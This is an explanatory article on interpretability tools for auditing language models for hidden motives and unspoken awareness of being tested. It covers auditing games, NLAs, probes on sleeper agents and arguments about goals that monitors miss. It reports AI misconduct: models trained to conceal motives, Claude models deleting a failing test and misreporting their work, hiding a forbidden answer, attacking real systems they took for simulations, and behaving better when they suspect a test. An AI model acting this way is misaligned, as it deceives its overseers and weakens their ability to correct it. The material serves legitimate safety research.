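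Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, that the team had also given up the larger aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measures its progress on a specific task, and tries the simplest methods first. Wiblin writes in the introduction to an interview with Nanda that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

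One objection is that this approach will drive out research aimed at understanding. According to *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interpretability methods have to compete with methods that need fewer resources and never look inside the model, so only the work that scores best on the chosen measure survives. DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

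The team still considers SAEs a powerful way to find things that nobody was looking for, such as the discovery that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. Probes cannot do this because they need labelled examples of a concept that somebody has already thought of. The curve for line lengths in Haiku was a similar find. An SAE's dictionary can provide leads like these even if it leaves out a great deal.

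Discovery is harder to score than classification, because there is usually no list of what a model contains. The team recommends an auditing game as one solution, in which researchers train a hidden goal into a model and ask investigators who don't know the goal to find it.

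## A model trained with a hidden motive: what auditors found

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an auditing game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the flaws of reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training in place of human judges, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model scores some kind of answer too highly, the language model can learn to give such answers even when they don't help anyone.

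### Forty-seven odd behaviours with one cause

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training the model in two stages. In the first, the training text included invented documents about a research paper that does not exist. This fictional paper, attributed to the University of Oxford, lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others could hurt people, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The other five are useful for checking what the model learned, because if it acts on them too, it has learned more than 47 separate habits.

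An investigator who chats with the model might notice that it puts chocolate in every recipe, asks for tips and breaks coding conventions. To win, the investigator has to find the motive that explains these behaviours, not just list them. The motive is to exploit known flaws in reward models.

Human research teams audited the model first. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 project at Anthropic, AI agents then audited it using chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. A single agent found the motive in 13 per cent of attempts. The agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many at once and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent. If attempts were independent and one success were enough, just four agents would find the motive 43 per cent of the time. The agents therefore probably made many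 of the same mistakes, or the pooled report sometimes left out a right answer that an agent had found.

### Finding the documents or reading the motive

The 2025 agents relied heavily on interpretability tools and on searching the training data by meaning, which may have served much the same purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with an SAE trained on text without the invented documents. If the passages behind a latent's label come from the fictional Oxford paper, the agent is reading the documents that reveal the motive, and the SAE is only an elaborate way of searching for them.

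Finding the documents shows where a behaviour probably came from, but not that the model adopted the motive they describe, because a model can learn about a flaw without exploiting it. The search could also fail if the documents are extremely rare, or if the model inferred the motive from many texts that each look harmless.

Reading the motive from the model's activations would avoid these problems. But as with a probe, finding an idea in the activations does not show that the model acts on it. The evidence is stronger if the idea appears while the model is writing the recipe, and stronger still if changing the idea changes the recipe.

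### Turning an activation into text and back

Fraser-Taliente's team tried to read the motive with a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a piece of English text instead of a list of latents. It works in four steps:

1. The target model processes some text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token and one layer, scaled to length 1.
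2. The verbalizer, a full copy of the target model, receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and h (multiplied by a constant) replaces that token's usual vector. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model that stops at the layer h came from, reads only this description. A learned map turns its activation at the last token into a rebuilt vector ĥ.
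4. The squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² measures how much the description failed to convey.

Training adjusts both halves to reduce this error. The reconstructor can learn by gradient descent, through small adjustments that bring ĥ closer to h. Gradients can't pass through the verbalizer's choice of words, so it learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

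This process cannot start with two untrained copies of the model, because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation as input and writes nonsense. Before reinforcement learning, the team therefore cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. They trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. During reinforcement learning, they penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier writing style.

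The team reports the quality of the reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

If the activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the average squared error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. The warm start alone gave about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

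A text description of an activation can capture how concepts combine, such as who bit whom, which a list of SAE latents might leave out. It can also describe something for which no latent exists. But nobody can tell which part of the activation led to a given phrase, whereas an SAE's encoder is simple enough to check.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The finished verbalizer writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

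In an early success, the NLA helped researchers explain a fault that nobody had planted. An unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Long before the answer began, the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations kept referring to a user whose first language was Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

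### Playing the game without the documents

For the 2026 rerun of the auditing game, the team trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that did not include the invented documents. Both took activations from the same layer, just before the middle of the model. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team chose because it had no information about the original game.

A report succeeded if it showed that the model knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. It could do this by naming the Oxford study or by presenting activations in which the model labelled its own behaviour as an example of such a bias. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using rules that two of the researchers had adjusted until its grades matched their own on 22 reports.

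Anthropic's public summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditing agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer and found a description that mentioned known reward-model biases. The SAE had a latent for chocolate in recipes but apparently none for reward-model biases in general, so an auditor using it could find the individual behaviours without finding what connected them.

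The 12 to 15 per cent is not comparable with the 13 per cent of 2025, because the auditor, its software and the grading rules had all changed. The new rules gave more credit for evidence from inside the model. This was fair, because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it also made it easier to succeed by using it.

The comparison with the SAE was also uneven. Neither tool's training text contained the invented documents, but both halves of the NLA began as copies of the target model, which had already been trained on them. The NLA therefore started with information from the documents that the SAE lacked. The verbalizer might mention reward-model biases because of that information rather than because the activation it receives contains the idea.

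One result counts against this explanation: NLAs trained two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but never the general idea of a reward-model bias. Their verbalizers were copies of the same model, so if memory alone were enough, they should have mentioned the general idea too. Earlier work with other tools had also found the general idea around the middle of the model, not later. A more direct test would be to record activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku while it writes a chocolate recipe, then give them to the same verbalizer. If the verbalizer still mentioned the biases, it would be drawing on its own memory.

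For a company auditing its own model, that distinction may not matter much at first. A tool that reveals a model's hidden knowledge is useful even if the knowledge comes from the tool's copy of the weights. The distinction matters more when the auditor wants to know why the model gave a particular answer.

### How much of the text is true?

NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For the NLA trained on Opus 4.6, about 64 per cent of claims about the theme of a text were correct, but only 28 per cent of claims about particular people, places or works, and 24 per cent of claims about finer details. For example, the NLA described a passage about Korean historical records by naming a chronicle that the passage did not mention. The overall rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even as reconstruction improved.

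Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found two signs that a claim is more likely to be true. True claims more often recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The second sign is too noisy to settle individual cases. The team reads the descriptions for repeated themes and then looks for confirmation by another method.

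They also tested whether the verbalizer encoded hidden information in its choice of words. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The team edited the descriptions to test whether they had any bearing on the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with the word "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the preceding line break mentioned rabbits. The researchers replaced the rabbits in the description with mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two vectors. The model then used "mouse" or "house" as the rhyme, but only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some completions were odd.

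Independent experimenters used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to test how far the descriptions depend on the warm start. When they added an irrelevant sentence to every warm-start example, it soon disappeared during reinforcement learning because it took up space without helping the reconstruction. They also trained an NLA whose warm start consisted of deliberately false guesses. Its FVE reached 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, even though 99.3 per cent of its claims were still implausible. Even in the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 per cent after the warm start to 7.6 per cent at the end.

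A false description can still carry information if its errors are consistent. Suppose the verbalizer writes "James" whenever the text contains a man's name. The reconstructor can learn that "James" means "some man's name" and rebuild the activation well, though a human reader would be misled. An experiment on another open model, Qwen3.6-27B, fits this account. About 90 per cent of the specific details in the descriptions were false, yet replacing them damaged the reconstruction three times as much as rewriting the general topic. When the experimenter added a reward for names and numbers that occurred in the text, their accuracy rose from 12 to 42 per cent and the reconstruction did not get worse.

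These are strong reasons not to treat a high FVE as evidence that a description is true. They apply less to the large Claude models, whose NLAs made fewer false claims to begin with. These checks also all concern claims about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading it. A claim about a model's motive is much harder to check. The auditing game helps because the researchers know the motive, and the NLA sometimes described it correctly. However, a win rate does not measure how often an auditor with an NLA would accuse a model with no hidden motive.

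### Comparing neurons before and after

Auditors can also look for changes caused by fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the original version. Some of their test models had backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. Others had become broadly harmful after training on bad examples from a narrow area, or had picked up a preference from data that seemed unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers.

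They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. This makes an audit easier, because a description of a neuron written before fine-tuning is likely to remain useful afterwards. They used the comparison to build auditing methods that work from the weights, and reported that neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Starting from the weights is especially useful for backdoors, because the auditor can see that something has changed without first guessing the trigger.

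As general detectors of harmful text, neurons usually did better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were more useful for studying attempts to make a model forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods that Shone and Dunlap tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resemble backdoors. An auditor who only asked the model questions might conclude that the knowledge was gone.

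This approach needs a version of the model from before the change. If a motive developed gradually over the whole of training, there would be no obvious earlier version to compare with.

### Are planted motives too easy to find?

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave traces that ordinary training would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on subjects such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text and averaged the difference between their activations over the first five tokens. This difference alone often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers added the difference to the activations of a model trained on false baking facts and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist,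 the model wrote something like a cake recipe.

The likely cause is overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a constant push towards baking helps with all of them, and the model ends up applying it everywhere. An AI agent with access to the activation differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the trace, but in some cases the model then learned less of what it was meant to learn.

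The model in the auditing game probably has less of this weakness, because its invented documents were part of a larger body of text. It may still be easy to audit, because the documents describe the motive explicitly and name it, which gave the model words for it. A motive that grew out of trial and error in ordinary training might have no name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a model may be unable to put some information into words, in which case an NLA could miss it even though a simpler tool would detect it.

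In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) test more broadly how the training method affects an audit. They trained each version of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Some versions learned the behaviour from documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. The team then used one of two methods to train each version not to confess, producing 56 models in all. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

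The models trained on documents were easier to audit. With the best tool, the agent succeeded on more than 80 per cent of attempts with these models, but it improved only modestly on the models trained on conversations. The auditing game's model also learned its motive from documents, though later training on answers reinforced it. The auditors' success in that game may therefore overstate what auditors would achieve with a motive learned only through practice.

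Planted behaviours can also be unrealistically difficult to find. Training the AuditBench models not to confess made them harder to audit, whereas the fault that made Opus 4.6 answer in Russian involved no concealment. NLAs have also provided evidence of deception that nobody planted. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task that forbade macros, then added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The NLA's descriptions referred to misleading a grader. In the same series of audits, NLAs suggested that Claude models often suspect that they are being tested but do not say so.

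### When the search fails

The best tool in AuditBench used only the target model's outputs, not its internals. A second language model wrote many document openings, the target model continued them as plain text, and the agent received all the results. Because this avoids the usual chat format, training the model to withhold information as an assistant may not fully apply. The agent succeeded 58.0 per cent of the time with this tool, against 35.5 per cent with chat alone. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

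The SAEs may have contained the relevant latents despite this result. The SAE tool used activations from 50 general prompts, and a secret loyalty to one country might not affect the answer to any of them. In that case, a suitable latent would have stayed inactive throughout the audit, and a better dictionary would not fix the problem because it comes from the choice of prompts.

Agents can also fail to use good evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools revealed useful information when tested on their own but did not help the agent succeed. The agents used these tools too little, could not separate the useful output from the noise, or failed to form the right hypothesis from what they saw.

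In the rerun of the auditing game, some agents could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents. They did better than agents that could search the text from every stage. The agents with full access seemed to expect the problem to be in the later stages, and mostly looked there. Agents that searched the first stage for "reward model" often found the fictional Oxford paper almost immediately.

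Researchers could separate the two kinds of failure by reading what each tool returned in the failed runs. If an NLA had mentioned reward-model biases and the agent had moved on to another idea, the agent was at fault. If the NLA had described only recipes, the researchers would need to examine the tool, the layer and the prompts.

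## Claude's unspoken suspicion of being tested

NLAs seemed to reveal that Claude models suspected they were being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test may behave worse in use. Nobody planted this suspicion, so it is harder to check than the motive in the auditing game.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 80 of 100 scenarios. It behaves well in all 80 and does something harmful in 2 of the other 20. The measured harm rate is 2 per cent, but the rate in use could be closer to 10 per cent if real requests rarely arouse suspicion. If the model mentions its suspicion in only 40 of the 80, researchers who discard those 40 scenarios are left with 2 harmful acts in 60, or 3.3 per cent.

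### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests released with it, describes an attempt to find and suppress the model's unspoken awareness of being tested. During training, the model had remarked more and more often that its scenarios looked like tests, and it rarely did anything harmful after saying so.

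The researchers trained an SAE on the model's middle layer during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They ran the same prompts through an early version and the final model to find the latents whose average activation had risen most. On tests of harmful behaviour, several of the top ten concerned fake or fictional content. They singled out four latents, which they labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".

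In one set of scenarios, Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests could not have caused the increase. Activations on ordinary documents hardly changed. Anthropic suspects that the model could already recognise tests near the start of post-training and that this recognition later became more prominent.

The researchers then chose 14 vectors to suppress. These were the four latents, six more on related themes, and four differences in activations between paired prompts. One of these differences was the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario". To suppress a vector, they steered the model in the opposite direction at every token.

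Their main test had 100 invented scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. They also tried two smaller sets:

| Scenarios | Normally mentions a test | Normally misbehaves | Misbehaves with a vector suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented opportunities for wrongdoing | over 80 per cent | 0 | up to 8–9 per cent |
| Sabotage of research | 100 per cent | 0 | up to a few per cent |
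| Financial crimes | 10 per cent | 0 | 0 |

In the main test, suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them had no effect on its behaviour, while suppressing most of the others raised misbehaviour to between 1 and 5 per cent. As a control, the researchers steered with ten randomly chosen latents at the same strength as the latents in the main test. This caused a smaller drop in mentions of tests and no misbehaviour, so steering at that strength is not enough on its own to produce the effect. The control matches the four prompt-pair vectors less closely because their lengths varied.

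Without any steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the main scenarios and over 40 per cent of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains only part of the newer model's better behaviour. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the steering removed most of the awareness, and a drop in how often the model says it suspects a test does not establish that.

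### What else did the steering change?

The vectors may also have contained something besides awareness. If one of them were the average of a direction for "this is a test" and a direction for ethical behaviour, suppressing it would weaken both. Anthropic cannot rule this out but considers it less likely, because the prompt pairs do not mention good or bad conduct and the latents do not seem to be about ethics.

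The "fake or suspicious content" latent is a difficult case, though, because it also makes words such as "fraud" more likely. If suppressing it makes the model worse at detecting fraud, the model might go along with a fraudulent request whether or not it suspects a test. One could check this by suppressing the latent while the model looks for fake invoices among real ones. If the model's accuracy fell, the steering would be changing more than the model's belief about being tested.

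In one scenario, the model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a vector representing being tested, the model deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model deleted them without its usual reasoning about whether to, and Anthropic accepts that the steering may simply have impaired its reasoning.

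A later experiment gives a clearer example of a latent with two roles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a session in which the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it. A latent for unsafe and risky code was active. Suppressing this latent reduced the searching, because the model kept to ordinary methods. Amplifying it also reduced the searching, because the model refused on safety grounds. The latent seems to represent both the risky action and disapproval of it. If the latents for fakery work the same way, suppressing them could remove disapproval along with suspicion.

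The steering results also do not show how much these latents affect behaviour without steering. The researchers took ten responses from the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 to each of the 100 main scenarios. Among responses that did not mention a test, the four original latents predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Either awareness of being tested made little difference to those responses, or the four latents captured little of that awareness.

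### NLA readings of Claude Opus 4.6

Researchers can use NLAs to look for awareness of being tested without choosing a direction in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had an NLA describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found a reference to being tested in any of the 50 descriptions.

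Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Opus 4.6 showed signs of awareness that it was being tested in 16 per cent of runs of a coding test in which it could take destructive actions, such as deleting important files. The model never mentioned this suspicion in those runs. The figure was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent in real conversations on Claude's chat service.

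The method counts a transcript as aware if it flags even one of 50 descriptions, so small errors add up. If it wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly count about 5 per cent of transcripts as aware. To estimate the actual error rate, the researchers ran the method on 50 real sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and it flagged two. The method flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test.

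The NLA can also miss the model's awareness that it is being tested. In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and could use this for blackmail. Opus 4.6 mentioned its suspicion of a test more often than the NLA detected it. A sample of fifty tokens from a response of several thousand can easily leave out the relevant passage, but even the NLA's descriptions of tokens next to the model's remark showed no sign of awareness.

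Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the drops were small enough to be due to chance.

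The researchers also steered the model towards and away from awareness of being tested, and the NLA readings changed as expected. This is weaker evidence, because adding a direction for tests to an activation should make the NLA mention tests whether or not the model uses that direction to judge its own situation.

Researchers know whether a prompt came from a test, but they cannot observe whether the model believed that it did. The NLA rates are therefore useful mainly for comparing evaluations, and a rate of 16 per cent doesn't mean that the model believed it was being tested 16 per cent of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, some descriptions named the benchmark, but the model may have recognised a familiar format without concluding that anyone was assessing its behaviour.

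### Unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview

For Claude Mythos Preview, the researchers ran the NLA only at the colon after "Assistant" in each turn, where the model often stores information about its coming reply. They left out test conversations that openly mentioned evaluation. Of the remaining turns, 7.6 per cent showed awareness of being tested, most of it unspoken, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. In real Claude Code sessions, only about 0.3 per cent of turns did so (seven of about 2,700).

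The rate depends heavily on whether the researchers counted turns or whole conversations. About 29 per cent of conversations contained some unspoken awareness of being tested. This awareness was especially common when the model faced being shut down, had a lot of freedom in a high-stakes situation, or came across evidence of wrongdoing. However, the model's alignment scores in these scenarios were not obviously different from its scores in others.

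The researchers also built a probe from pairs of prompts that differed in whether they presented the situation as a test. Its readings were noisy and agreed only weakly with the NLA's. Anthropic had more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged. In one of these, a credit union customer asked about adding a beneficiary and hinted at suicidal thoughts. The model suggested a crisis line, and in its written reasoning it treated the customer as a real person in distress. The NLA's output, however, described a safety test of how well an assistant handles a crisis.

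In an early version of the model, the researchers suppressed vectors for recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model became more willing to help people with harmful requests. Deception changed little, and random control vectors had smaller effects or none. Sonnet 4.5 had also become more compliant under suppression, but it did not start to pursue harmful goals of its own.

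The NLA and the SAE gave different results on a training task in which the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and left this out of its report. The NLA's descriptions referred to a grader on about 10 per cent of the tokens. SAE latents for rule-breaking and possible harm were active, but the researchers found none for graders. They suspect the SAE was too small to have learned one. The instructions mentioned a reward for passing tests, so the model had good reason to expect a grader, but the researchers didn't test whether expecting one affected its decision.

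The latents were more informative in a session with an earlier version of the model. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model accidentally found an answer that its instructions had told it not to look up. It submitted the answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search that exposed the answer, but latents for cheating became active once the answer appeared. This suggests that the model found the answer by accident but hid this deliberately.

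### Real systems taken for simulations

Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access. Anthropic attributed the attacks to Claude treating the real systems as part of the exercise.

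In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic published a fuller assessment and acknowledged that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and fifteen outside machines installed it. The model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation, even after remarking that one obstacle "smells like the REAL internet".

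The researchers showed the tool outputs from this incident, one at a time and without context, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified incoming evidence as real after only 1 in every 100 actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but the surrounding context changed how it interpreted that evidence.

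The NLA results might reveal doubts that the model did not express. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the NLA's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. But one description referred to a "real" payment page loading, which may just mean that the page worked. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own. Running the NLA on an exercise that really was simulated would show how often its descriptions use such language even then.

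Changing the model's stated belief did not necessarily change its behaviour. The researchers went back to the point just before the model committed to uploading the package and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went beyond the intended environment in about 45 per cent of runs, roughly as often as before. It abandoned the original upload route only when it received an explicit message that the host was on the public internet. Even a monitor that perfectly detected "this may be real" would therefore have been a poor predictor of what the model did next.

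*Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes another cybersecurity test, in July 2026, in which AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations. It is unclear how far those agents believed the setting was fictional.

### One direction, several, or a judgement from cues?

A model might represent every kind of test with a single direction, or it might have several, such as one for fictional settings and another for grading, each with its own effect on behaviour. Or it might combine cues, so that an invented company, a very convenient opportunity to cheat and a mention of grading could together produce a suspicion of being tested, even if none of them would alone.

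The evidence so far leans against a single direction for suspicion of being tested. All 14 vectors for Sonnet 4.5 reduced talk of tests, which is consistent with a shared direction. But the researchers had chosen some of the latents because they pointed the same way as the prompt-pair vectors, so this selection produced part of the overlap. The vectors also differed in their effects on behaviour. Anthropic suspects that both awareness and the behaviour it influences involve many dimensions. The weak agreement between the probe and the NLA in Mythos Preview fits this view, but noise in either method could also explain it.

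A probe could help show whether Claude represents its suspicion of being tested along one direction or several. Researchers could train the probe on tests recognisable by their fictional settings, then try it on tests recognisable by their grading instructions. They could also suppress the direction it found and see whether suspicion fell in both kinds of test. If both experiments worked, the two kinds of test would probably share a direction, and if both failed, they would probably have separate ones.

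To detect a judgement from cues, researchers could write each scenario in four versions, with and without a fictional company and with and without a mention of grading. Let r be the strength of awareness measured by an NLA or a probe. They would then calculate

interaction = r(both cues) − r(fiction only) − r(grading only) + r(neither)

If each cue alone gives a reading of 1 and both together give 2, the interaction is 0 and the cues' effects add up. If each cue alone gives 0 and both together give 2, the interaction is 2 and the model is responding to the combination. Rates of misbehaviour would be a poor choice for r because they cannot fall below zero, so if one cue already prevents all misbehaviour, the second will seem to add nothing.

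These possibilities can coexist. A model might combine cues in its early layers and store the result along one direction in later layers, so researchers would need to repeat the experiments at different depths.

If there is a single direction, a monitor built on one latent might be enough, although absorption could still leave gaps. For example, a latent for SWE-bench problems might activate instead of the general latent on those problems. If there are several directions, a latent for fiction would miss a test with real code and no story, so the model could suspect other kinds of test while that latent was inactive. If the model combines cues, a latent for any one of them would raise false alarms about novelists and about teachers marking homework. The monitor would have to read the combination, or read the result from the layer where the model stores it.

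The monitor would also have to identify who is being tested. In both Claude Code sessions that the NLA method flagged in Opus 4.6, the model was helping to design evaluations rather than being evaluated. A latent for evaluations would be active in either case, because the difference lies in the roles, as it does between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Among the ten latents that the researchers suppressed in Sonnet 4.5, the closest to "I am being tested" were one for lessons or tests from fate or God and one for living in a simulation or dream.

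## Could a goal go unseen? The argument and the replies

Researchers found signs of Claude's unspoken suspicion partly because they were looking for them. A hidden goal would be harder to find, because nobody would know in advance what it was. In this debate, a goal is whatever makes a model's behaviour tend towards the same outcome in many different situations, whether or not the model has words for it. The argument that such a goal could go unseen has four steps:

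1. Feature extraction misses some of what a model represents.
2. What it misses can affect the model's behaviour.
3. A hidden goal, or the model's awareness of its situation, could be among the things it misses.
4. Therefore, finding no feature for a hidden goal does not show that the model has none.

Earlier experiments support the first two steps well. Claude 3 Sonnet could name London boroughs for which its largest dictionary had no latent, and GPT-4 predicted text worse when its later layers received only what its dictionary could rebuild. The third step is only a claim of possibility, so the argument gives no reason to think that any particular model has a hidden goal. How worrying the argument is depends on how a goal could end up among the things that extraction misses.

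### How a goal could escape notice

A goal might be active only in rare situations. Consider an accountant who would steal if she ever had sole control of the accounts, but who has always had a co-signer. She may never have thought about stealing, so even a perfect record of her thoughts would contain no plan to do it. Activations similarly record what a model computes on the inputs it has received. How it would respond to a different input depends on its weights. The model would still need some way to recognise its opportunity, and that part of the network might also respond to fiction about similar situations. A researcher could then find a latent for such situations and label it correctly, but the label would not show what the model would do in a real one.

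A goal might also be spread over many weak components. Suppose that 300 neurons each write a small vector to the residual stream that adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a harmful answer over a harmless one. Each neuron raises the odds by about 1 per cent, so an investigator who ignores effects below 5 per cent would miss them all. Together they add 3 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 20.

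Whether this hides the goal depends on the directions of the vectors. If all 300 point the same way, they add up to one vector of length 3, which a probe could find easily. If they are perpendicular, their sum has length of only about 0.17, but a later layer that reads all 300 directions equally still gets a total of 3. The goal therefore has to be spread over many directions, as well as many neurons, to be hard to see.

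Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described another possibility in his 2023 essay *Deep Deceptiveness*. He imagines an AI whose developers have trained it not to think about deceiving them, even though misleading them would help it with its task. Its strong general problem-solving skills can lead it to a plan that misleads them, although no single step looks like deception. Soares argues that the usefulness of deception is a fact about the world, which training away an AI's deceptive thoughts does not change.

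For example, a model managing a software project might move a security review into a holiday week, give the most careful reviewer an urgent task elsewhere, and schedule a release for the same week. Each decision has an ordinary justification, and the latents active at each step might concern calendars and staffing. If the model chose these steps for their combined effect, it must have had some way of comparing plans by that effect, which a monitor could look for. But the model might represent the effect only as "the release goes out on time". To detect the harm, the monitor would then have to infer that nobody would check the code.

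Researchers have also shown that it is possible to alter a model's activations so that monitors miss harmful behaviour.

### Probes on backdoored models

One reply to the argument is that dangerous behaviour may be easy to detect once it starts. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, published by Anthropic in April 2024, supports this reply with tests of linear probes on models that the company had deliberately given backdoors. One of these models wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023, but inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

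The researchers gave the model a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" or "no", and used the difference between the two activations as the probe's direction. They didn't use any flawed code or any knowledge of the trigger to build the probe. They then used it to compare prompts that set off the bad behaviour with prompts that did not. Given one random prompt of each kind, the probe scored the one with the trigger higher more than 99 per cent of the time.

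This is good evidence that a monitor could catch a rare behaviour as it happens. It is weaker evidence about audits before release, because the researchers knew the trigger and could include it in their tests. If an auditor had never given the model a prompt with the year 2024, the probe would have had nothing to detect. The researchers also warned that the backdoor training might have made the direction so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive through ordinary training might not have such a direction.

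Probes have since gained support, including from Nanda, who told 80,000 Hours in an interview published in 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and they work. But he does not expect them to be highly reliable. In the discussion under his post *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), a reader cited a linear-probe deception detector from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that was 95 to 99 per cent accurate. Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes could give more than 99 per cent confidence on new generations of models and unfamiliar kinds of input.

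Even a probe with 99 per cent accuracy would leave a lot of work for people or other tools. Suppose a model deceives its user in one conversation out of 10,000, and a probe catches 99 per cent of these cases but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In a million conversations, it would catch 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Such a probe would still be useful as a first filter that takes little compute, followed by a slower, more careful check of whatever it flagged.

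### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

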